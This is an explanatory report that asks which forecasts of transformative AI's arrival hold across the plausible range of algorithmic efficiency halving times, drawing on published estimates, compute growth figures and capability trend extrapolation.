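# Which conclusions about AI arrival hold across the plausible range of efficiency doubling times

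## What a halving time is and what it means for a conclusion to be robust

Developers train an AI model by having computers perform arithmetic operations that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text or carries out tasks well. Each operation is called a FLOP, and the total number in a training run is its training compute. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science.

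A developer can make a more capable model by buying more compute or by using compute more efficiently, through better model designs or cleaner data. Compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, according to the same review. Researchers also keep finding efficiency improvements, so the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend on how fast it falls, as do many plans to govern AI through the chips and training runs it needs. Credible estimates of that speed differ about elevenfold, so it matters which conclusions would hold wherever in that range the true figure lies.

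### The halving time

In an early measurement for OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. They took the performance of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, as a fixed target, then re-implemented popular open-source models from later years and worked out how much compute each needed to match it. The requirement had dropped 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the pace as one halving every 16 months.

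The halving time, H, is the number of months in which the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by half. Some authors call it the efficiency doubling time. The number is the same, because a developer who needs half as much compute for a given result can do twice as much with the same compute. A shorter halving time means faster progress.

Efficiency gains are usually called "algorithmic progress", which is slightly misleading because a halving time combines gains from better model recipes with gains from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's public model recipe and each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute requirement 12-fold and better model recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. The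 split may differ for the largest models, which have capacity to spare and gain less from careful filtering.

Published halving times also differ partly because researchers measure ability in different ways. Ho and colleagues used perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, to compare more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that prediction error measured after the first stage of training leaves out the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the research group Epoch AI used a broader scale built on AI benchmarks and found that the training compute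 needed for the same capability falls around sixfold each year, a halving time of 4.6 months.

### Effective compute

Forecasters want a single number for how far AI has come, so they multiply the two sources of progress:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gained since a reference year

Tom Davidson used this equation in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. In his example, one FLOP used with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten used with 2020 software. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which gives year-by-year probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI, likewise converts "physical FLOP" into "effective FLOP" by adjusting for algorithmic progress.

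Ho and colleagues report that the physical compute behind leading models grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. Extending their halving time over the same period gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Multiplied together, these mean that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. By this accounting, a developer in 2014 would have needed about 22 billion times the compute then used for leading models to build one as good as those of 2023.

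That last sentence is somewhat doubtful. Nobody in the dataset achieved a 22,000-fold saving, and Ho and colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that today's methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the difficulty with a graph of ability against training compute. In the simple picture, a new method shifts the whole line sideways, so the saving is the same at every size of run. If the new method also makes the line steeper, the saving is larger for big runs than for small ones, and no single multiplier describes it. Effective compute is a useful measure, but it is most reliable near the scale at which the measurements were taken.

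### Converting between units

Published sources state the rate in several ways. If compute requirements halve every H months, they halve 12/H times a year, so the annual efficiency factor (how many times less compute the same capability needs after one year) is

annual factor = 2^(12/H)

Forecasts often cover such large multiples that it is easier to count factors of ten, or orders of magnitude (OOMs). Taking the base-10 logarithm of the annual factor gives

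OOMs per year = 12 × log₁₀(2) / H = 3.61/H

The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, converts two well-known figures this way. A guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, becomes 6 months, and an estimate of around 3× a year becomes 7.5 months.

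This report tests each conclusion below against five halving times that span the credible estimates. The fastest is close to the top of the range in *The Closing Window* (2026), where efficiency grows 60× a year. At the slowest, efficiency takes almost two years to double.

| Halving time H (months) | Annual efficiency factor | OOMs per year | Months for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 1.81 | 7 |
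| 5 | 5.3 | 0.72 | 17 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 27 |
| 14 | 1.8 | 0.26 | 47 |
| 22 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 73 |

The longest halving time is eleven times the shortest, and the OOMs per year differ by the same ratio. The annual factors differ by much more, and compounding widens the gap every year. Ho and colleagues' interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. Over a decade, the length of the period they studied, a 14-month halving time gives an efficiency gain of about 380, while a 5-month halving time gives nearly 17 million. With the same millionfold growth in physical compute, effective compute rises 380-million-fold in the first case and 17-trillion-fold in the second. A nine-month difference in halving time therefore changes effective compute by more than four orders of magnitude over a decade.

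### The test

We first state the claim precisely enough that it could be false. We then fix every other input at a stated value, vary H across the five test values, and check whether the verdict on the claim changes.

The most important claims are hard to make precise because they concern events that people describe loosely. Many are about transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that sets off a transition at least as great as the rise of farming or the industrial revolution. Karnofsky knew that this left a great deal to judgment and added a more detailed version. Under it, an AI system would qualify if it could do the whole job of human scientists in developing a technology that brings about such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the work behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016,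 or over half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would qualify if it became the main driver of such a transition.

In this report, transformative AI means AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the first industrial revolution did. That bar is higher than most readers assume, and a chatbot with a billion users would not meet it on popularity alone. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, attributes some of the confusion to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes that followed the Black Death and the two world wars.

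With a claim pinned down, the test gives one of three verdicts.

A conclusion is **robust** if it is the same at all five test values of the halving time. One example is that the compute needed to match a given model will fall at least tenfold within seven years. Even at the longest halving time, 22 months, a tenfold fall takes 73 months, just over six years.

A conclusion is **conditionally robust** if the answer is the same at all five halving times, but only while another named input stays within stated bounds. Suppose the claim is that effective compute in the largest training runs will grow at least fivefold next year. If physical compute grows 3.5-fold or more, the claim holds even at the slowest rate of efficiency progress. If physical compute only doubles, the claim is true at a halving time of 8 months and false at 14.

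A conclusion is **not robust** if the answer changes within the range. For example, if the deadline for that tenfold fall is three years instead of seven, the claim holds at halving times of 2, 5 and 8 months but fails at 14 and 22.

A recent forecast of AI progress depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI that helps with AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without new hardware or human researchers. The acceleration happened in 49% of simulated cases overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The other inputs varied at random across these cases. Learning the efficiency rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Efficiency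 in the model refers to running AI systems, although the estimates behind it come largely from studies of training.

### Why vague claims pass so easily

Suppose a friend leaves at 8:00 a.m. to cycle 60 kilometres to your house, and you know only that she averages between 10 and 25 kilometres an hour. She will arrive between 10:24 a.m. and 2:00 p.m. "She'll be here before dark" is true at every speed in the range. "She'll be here by noon" is true only if she averages at least 15. "She'll be here within a quarter of an hour of noon" is true only if she averages between about 14 and 16, so it is false at most speeds in the range.

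The claim about nightfall holds because it allows for nearly any speed, but that also makes it useless to someone deciding when to start cooking lunch. It also depends on the length of the route. If the ride were 150 kilometres, the cyclist would arrive at eleven at night at her slowest speed, so the claim is only conditionally robust. Her possible speeds differ by a factor of just 2.5. Across an elevenfold range of efficiency rates, a claim that names a narrow window is very unlikely to hold unless the efficiency rate barely affects the result.

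Karnofsky made the same tradeoff between strength and robustness explicit in 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10% and called that view moderately robust. For high robustness, he was willing to claim only 1%. By "robust" he meant that a maximally thorough investigation would still support the figure, which is a broader standard than whether a conclusion holds when a single input changes. Under either standard, the value of finding a claim robust depends on how informative the claim is, and a claim that fails the test may still be the more useful one to investigate.

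The method can mislead because other inputs may change along with H. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat spending on compute as a source of algorithmic progress, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that save more compute the larger the training run. H may also change over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare jumps, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

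## How fast efficiency improves and how uncertain the estimates are

The test values run from 2 to 22 months because that is roughly the interval in the best-known study, by Ho and colleagues. Most later estimates, some faster and some slower, fall inside that interval. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

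### The reference study

Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency gains from results that other researchers had mostly already published, because training models of many sizes with the methods of 2012, 2016 and 2020 and comparing them would be very expensive. They gathered more than 400 language models with scores on three long-used text collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models had the score, date, model size and amount of training text that the analysis needed.

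The analysis starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β set how fast.

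Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that this bonus grows at a steady exponential rate. The data term becomes

B/D^β × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a reference year. Two things now reduce the error: more data, with strength β, and the passage of time, with strength β_year. The time in which data efficiency doubles depends on the ratio of the two:

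T_D = (β / β_year) × ln 2

The parameter term gives a second doubling time, T_N, in the same way. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, compute efficiency would double every 8. The estimated doubling time depends on how much the error fell with time compared with how much it fell with size, so anything that distorts either measurement also distorts the estimate.

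The study exists in two versions with the same central estimate, 8 months, but very different intervals. The preprint's abstract gives 5 to 14 months at 95% confidence. The abstract of the version Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference gives 2 to 22 months at 90%. A lower confidence level should make an interval narrower, so the wider one must come from some other change, which can be found in the body of each version.

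| Version | Variants of the formula | Median (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred one (headline) | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Preprint | Ten best, pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| NeurIPS | Preferred one | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| NeurIPS | All those plotted, pooled (headline) | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 |

Ho and colleagues had tested about 90 variants of their formula. The preprint's headline came from the single variant they preferred, while the NeurIPS headline pools many variants and so includes the uncertainty about which formula is right. The preprint already contained a pooled interval nearly as wide, but not in its abstract. New data also played a part. Anson Ho, the first author, later attributed the extra width to updated data in a newsletter for Epoch AI, and the preferred variant's own estimate did move from 8.4 to 6.1 months. But that variant's interval is about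 as wide, in proportion, as it was before. (The NeurIPS version is also inconsistent about the confidence level of the pooled interval, which is 90% in the abstract and 95% in the body.)

The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, although its fast end is suspect. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of such short halving times. They had few models from before 2017, and developers were scaling up while also improving their methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

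Studies of other kinds of AI give similar figures. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated statistically that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown's earlier measurements gave 16 months. Dorner (2021) found that the amount of practice game-playing and robot-control systems need halves every 5 to 18 months.

### Later estimates from benchmarks and prices

The reference study stops in 2023 and scores models only on how well they predict text. Epoch AI's benchmark study of December 2025 covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It first places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. It then assumes that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

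C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is how much ability rises per unit increase in the natural log of training compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so differences in ability between them should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which is a halving time of 4.6 months.

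Each family has only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family one uses. Llama 2 gives an efficiency gain of about 4× a year, a halving time of 6 months, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×, or 2.8 months. With statistical error included, the results range from 1× a year, which is no progress, to 50×. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to reject it.

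Gundlach and colleagues, in a 2025 study quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimated efficiency gains from the falling price of a given benchmark score. They used only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining decline was about 3× a year, a halving time of 7.5 months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimate about 3× a year, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

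The fall in prices is weaker evidence for the 8-month figure than it appears, because prices reflect what it costs to run a model, and a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, suspects that most of the fall comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one.

### Catching up is faster than pushing ahead

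The fastest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each score level, Scher kept only the models that had needed less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The line's slope is the rate at which the compute needed to reach that score fell.

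A weighted average of the slopes, using weights Scher set by judgement, is about 60× a year, a halving time of 2 months. The median slope is 16× a year, a halving time of 3 months. The individual slopes range from about 2× to almost 30,000× a year. Scher's overall view was more moderate than the title, at 20× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that the result depended on two wasteful models. The critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of similar ability would look like a breakthrough. Scher had already described such a case. About a week after Grok 3 came out, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level with much less compute, by outside estimates, even though training had not become vastly more efficient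 in that week.

When Scher excluded the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but still thought the method exaggerates efficiency gains, since developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and recent models score higher partly by using more compute when they answer. Their forecasts for the following year were still close, with Scher expecting the compute needed for a given score to fall 20-fold and the critic expecting about 13-fold.

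Both forecasts are about catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress, the efficiency gained in training the most capable models, is much harder to observe. Measuring it directly would require building today's best models with old methods and seeing how much more compute that took.

Catch-up should normally be faster than reaching a new level of ability, because only a developer who is catching up has a better model to learn from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. The usual accounting overstates the saving, because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

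The catch-up rate determines how quickly a law that covers models above a certain amount of training compute becomes outdated, because more developers become able to reach a dangerous capability with less compute. The date when AI first gains a new ability depends on frontier progress. Scher did not offer the figure of 60× a year for forecasting arrival dates.

### When developers choose how much compute to use

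Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, challenges the reference study's assumption that efficiency depends only on the date, which treats every developer in a given year as having equally good methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability. Improvements shared by all developers came to only 7.5-fold over the whole period studied.

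These differences would do little harm if they were random, but developers know something about how good their methods are when they decide how much compute and data to use. Suppose two labs train models in the same year, and the second lab's methods are half as efficient as the first's. The second lab learns this from small experiments, uses twice as much compute to compensate, and ends up with an equally good model.

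A statistician who sees only sizes, dates and scores would conclude that doubling the compute achieved nothing. With many such cases in the data, the estimated benefit of scale is too low. Models did improve a great deal over the years, so underestimating the benefit of scale means attributing too much of that improvement to the passage of time. In the formula, β is too small relative to β_year, which makes the estimated halving time too short.

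The bias can also make progress look slower than it was. If the labs with the most data also have the best methods, the statistician credits scale with gains that came from methods. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger, but simulated both using the real dataset sizes and dates from the reference study and invented differences between labs. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when labs with worse methods tended to use more data, and 16.5% when labs with better methods did. These estimates depend on how much the labs are assumed to differ.

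Whitfill also gives a reason to think that the reference study overestimates the rate of progress. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed and this bias cannot arise, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means that they overstated the rate about ninefold, so a halving time of 8 months would become six years.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and there's a good reason to discount it. The formula that Ho and colleagues preferred leaves out E, the error that no model can remove. This makes every improvement, whether from data or from time, look smaller as a share of the total error. That should shrink β and β_year together, so their ratio, which sets the halving time, should stay about the same. Ho and colleagues checked this and found that leaving out E made no practical difference to their halving times.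 A low β is therefore not strong evidence of a ninefold error. The underlying criticism, which Anson Ho has called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", still stands.

### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments avoid the selection problem, because the researcher decides which methods to use at which size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and at first could not find most of the progress they were looking for. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All of them together, including the switch to the modern type of model, reduced it by 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains would have suggested 21.7×, so combining published improvements this way will give too high a total.

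Even with allowances for improvements they had not tested, the total stayed under 100×. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated 22,000×.

Much of the difference appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained models at a range of sizes. Today's language models use the Transformer, a design introduced in 2017 that replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 7.9× at an easy error target to 29× at a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives 352×. A 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data added another 3.7×. Changes that help about equally at every scale, including one whose value the researchers took from other studies, added 2.6× in all.

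The total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, which is a halving time of 11 months. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same years is about 20×, and the halving time is about 30 months. So the halving time from the same inventions is almost three times as long for a small developer as for a large one.

The estimated rate of improvement also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it does not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because it is always twice the Transformer's.

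Byrnes is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If the field had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones, algorithms would not have improved after the switch. But the reference study's method would still report an extra tenfold improvement if the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at the scale of 2025. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018. That is about 30% a year, or a halving time of 32 months.

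Engineers also keep getting more out of their chips, but Byrnes doubts that such gains can compound for long. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, and a number can't take up less than one bit.

Byrnes admits to being no expert on training language models, and the 30% leaves out better data, which Byrnes considers important. The post also offers a check based on GPT-2, which OpenAI trained for about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its performance for $73 with a program called nanochat. That is about a 600-fold drop in cost, or a halving every 9 months on average. Byrnes roughly attributes 6× of the drop to cheaper hardware, 2.5× to better use of that hardware, 5× to learning algorithms and 8× to data. Only the last two reduce the number of FLOP needed, and together they reduce it 40-fold, a halving time of about 16 months.

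Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers Gundlach and colleagues' results a plausible explanation of why measured progress has been so fast. Ho thinks their annual rate can't be compared cleanly with earlier estimates, because the two measure somewhat different things. Ho also points to gaps in the evidence. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10^23. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that help only at scale, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

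Scale dependence matters most for forecasts in which compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so if compute stays fixed, ability eventually stops rising however good the algorithms become. Researchers short of compute might look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Still, every halving time above comes from a period when compute was growing quickly, so none of them can be safely applied to a period when it isn't.

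### Which values to trust

Three more estimates from 2026 vary widely. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, counting all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. Patel and Han's experiments found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes over six years. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44×, or roughly 1.9× a year.

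| Estimate | What it covers | Annual factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 60 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All stages of training | 10 | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI, benchmark study | Most capable models | 6 | 4.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Cost of running models | 3 | 7.5 |
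| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Algorithms at 2023 scale | 2.1 | 11 |
| Patel and Han, gains multiplied | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 13 |
| Gundlach | Algorithms, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 18 |

The test values of 5, 8 and 14 months have the best support. Researchers using quite different data and methods have estimated doubling times of about 4 to 14 months, and at least one simple comparison gives a similar range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year, doubling every 5 to 12 months.

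A halving time of 2 months, or about 60× a year, is plausible but fast for catch-up progress and unlikely for frontier progress. Ho finds even 10× a year hard to reconcile with the similarity between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later, because that rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over that period. At 60× a year, the gain would be about 47 billion-fold.

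The slowest test value, 22 months, is reasonable for better algorithms alone but pessimistic for everything that reduces training compute. It comes from the tail of the pooled interval in the reference study, and the nearest central estimate, Gundlach's 18 months, leaves out better data. The test includes it because selection bias could have made the published estimates too fast. *The Closing Window* cites a range of 3× to 60× a year, which would exclude every halving time longer than about 8 months.

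The true value could lie outside the range. Tadepalli notes that estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and Ho's 80% interval of about 2 to 12 months leaves a one-in-five chance that the value is lower or higher. The slow estimates of around 30 months apply to very small training runs or to learning algorithms alone, and the six-year estimate depends on a doubtful comparison of exponents. For large training runs as a whole, a halving time much longer than 22 months would be hard to reconcile with what developers can now do with the amount of compute they used a few years ago.

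If the true halving time has moved outside the range since 2025, it has more likely become shorter than 2 months than longer than 22. None of the estimates fully captures improvements in the later stages of training, where developers have recently made much of their progress, because developers publish too little about the compute those stages use. AI companies also report that AI is speeding up their research. The sharp fall in prediction error that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe began in early 2026, after the period that most of these estimates cover. That fall could reflect more compute, better methods or both, so a halving time can't be calculated from it alone.

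## How a halving time sets an arrival date, and when it cancels out

To turn a halving time into an arrival date, a forecaster also needs the growth rate of physical compute and the requirement gap. The requirement gap is the number of OOMs of effective compute between today's systems and those that would reach a stated milestone.

### The arrival formula

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so in OOMs the two growth rates simply add. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year, it closes log₁₀(g) OOMs of the gap. Efficiency closes another 3.61/H. The time to arrival is therefore

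years to arrival = requirement gap / (log₁₀ g + 3.61/H)

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is six OOMs, so that with today's methods the milestone would take a million times as much compute as today's systems did. If compute grows fourfold a year, it closes 0.60 OOMs of the gap annually. At a halving time of 8 months, efficiency gains close another 0.45. The total is 1.05 OOMs a year, so the milestone arrives in 5.7 years.

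| Halving time H (months) | Efficiency's share of growth, with compute growing 4× a year | Years to arrival, compute growing 4× a year | Years, compute growing 2.5× | Years, compute not growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21% | 7.8 | 10.7 | 37 |
| 14 | 30% | 7.0 | 9.1 | 23 |
| 8 | 43% | 5.7 | 7.1 | 13 |
| 5 | 55% | 4.5 | 5.4 | 8 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3 |

The halving times differ elevenfold, but with compute growing fourfold a year, the arrival times differ only about threefold. Compute growth closes 0.60 orders of magnitude of the gap each year however fast efficiency improves, which limits how late the milestone can arrive. Without compute growth, efficiency has to close the whole gap, so the arrival times also differ elevenfold.

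A small error in the halving time H matters more when efficiency provides a larger share of total growth. When H is 8 months, efficiency provides 43% of the growth, so a 10% longer halving time makes the wait until arrival about 4% longer. If compute isn't growing, efficiency provides all of the growth, and the same error makes the wait 10% longer.

In this example, "within eight years" is conditionally robust. It holds at all five halving times if compute grows fourfold a year, but fails at 14 and 22 months if compute grows 2.5-fold. "Within five years" fails at halving times of 8 months or longer, even with fourfold growth. An error in the gap also changes the arrival date, and changes it more when progress is slow. With fourfold compute growth, adding one order of magnitude to the gap delays arrival by 1.3 years at a halving time of 22 months and by 0.4 years at 2 months.

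Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* makes the same comparison many times with different inputs, and counts the milestone as reached in the first year when effective compute exceeds the requirement, which it states in terms of 2023 algorithms. The year matters because a forecaster who states the requirement in terms of 2023 algorithms but counts efficiency gains from 2018 would count five years of progress twice.

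The model also drops the assumption of constant growth. Growth in spending on a training run slows as spending approaches a maximum share of world output, and efficiency gains level off at a ceiling. The ceiling comes from an internal poll, and its median is about five OOMs above the methods of the early 2020s, so in more than half of the simulated futures efficiency alone could never close a six-OOM gap. If there is such a ceiling, the 37 and 23 years in the table's last column are too optimistic.

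### How fast compute is growing

The leading developers' total compute is now growing roughly fourfold a year. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Because chips keep improving, compute grows faster than spending. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that each company's data centres would draw 2.5 to 3 times as much power by the end of the year, and concluded that their computing capacity would grow about fourfold.

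The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer growing fourfold a year in an industry growing 2.5-fold increases its share of the world's AI compute by 60% a year. If it started with a tenth of that compute, it would have all of it in five years. Leading developers can outgrow chip production for a while, but 2.5-fold is the safer assumption for a ten-year forecast unless chip production speeds up.

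Some slowing is already visible in OpenAI's plans. The company expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, Epoch AI calculates, OpenAI's power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold. Money is probably not the immediate obstacle, at least judging by the Anthropic build-out that Hutcheson examines in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*

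A company uses only part of its compute for training, because it also runs experiments and serves customers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have usually been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. If training compute for the best models has been growing less than fourfold a year, efficiency accounts for a larger share of progress than in the table, and an arrival date calculated from a fixed gap is more sensitive to H.

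### Forecasts that extend a trend in ability

Many forecasters extrapolate from the past capabilities of the best models instead of estimating a requirement gap. One popular measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it has a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Contractors first attempt the tasks to establish how long each one takes a person. An AI agent then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its success rate by task length to find where it crosses 50%.

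Time horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now double about every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold a year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the current pace, models would reach that in nine or ten months, and at the older pace in about a year and a half. A month-long time horizon would not mean that AI could do any month of professional work, because the tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions, and METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

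That calculation doesn't use a halving time. The reason is easiest to see with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, the top score rose from about 132 in May 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, a milestone 45 points above today's best model would be three years away.

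Suppose that compute grew fourfold a year during that rise. If the halving time was 22 months, effective compute grew 0.77 OOMs a year, so each OOM was worth about 20 points and the remaining 45 points will take 2.3 OOMs. If the halving time was 2 months, effective compute grew 2.4 OOMs a year over the same rise, so each OOM was worth only 6 points and the remaining 45 points will take 7.2 OOMs. The shorter halving time makes the remaining gap about three times as large, but effective compute also grows about three times as fast, so the milestone is three years away in both cases.

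In general,

requirement gap = points needed × (OOMs gained per year / points gained per year)

years to arrival = requirement gap / OOMs gained per year = points needed / points gained per year

A trend forecast gives the same date at all five halving times if compute and efficiency both keep growing as they did while the trend was forming. A shorter halving time then adds more orders of magnitude of effective compute each year, but it raises the number needed by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

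In a forecast built on the arrival formula, a shorter halving time leaves the gap unchanged and brings the arrival date forward only if the requirement comes from something other than past progress. The *Direct Approach interactive model*, for example, derives its requirement from a scaling law.

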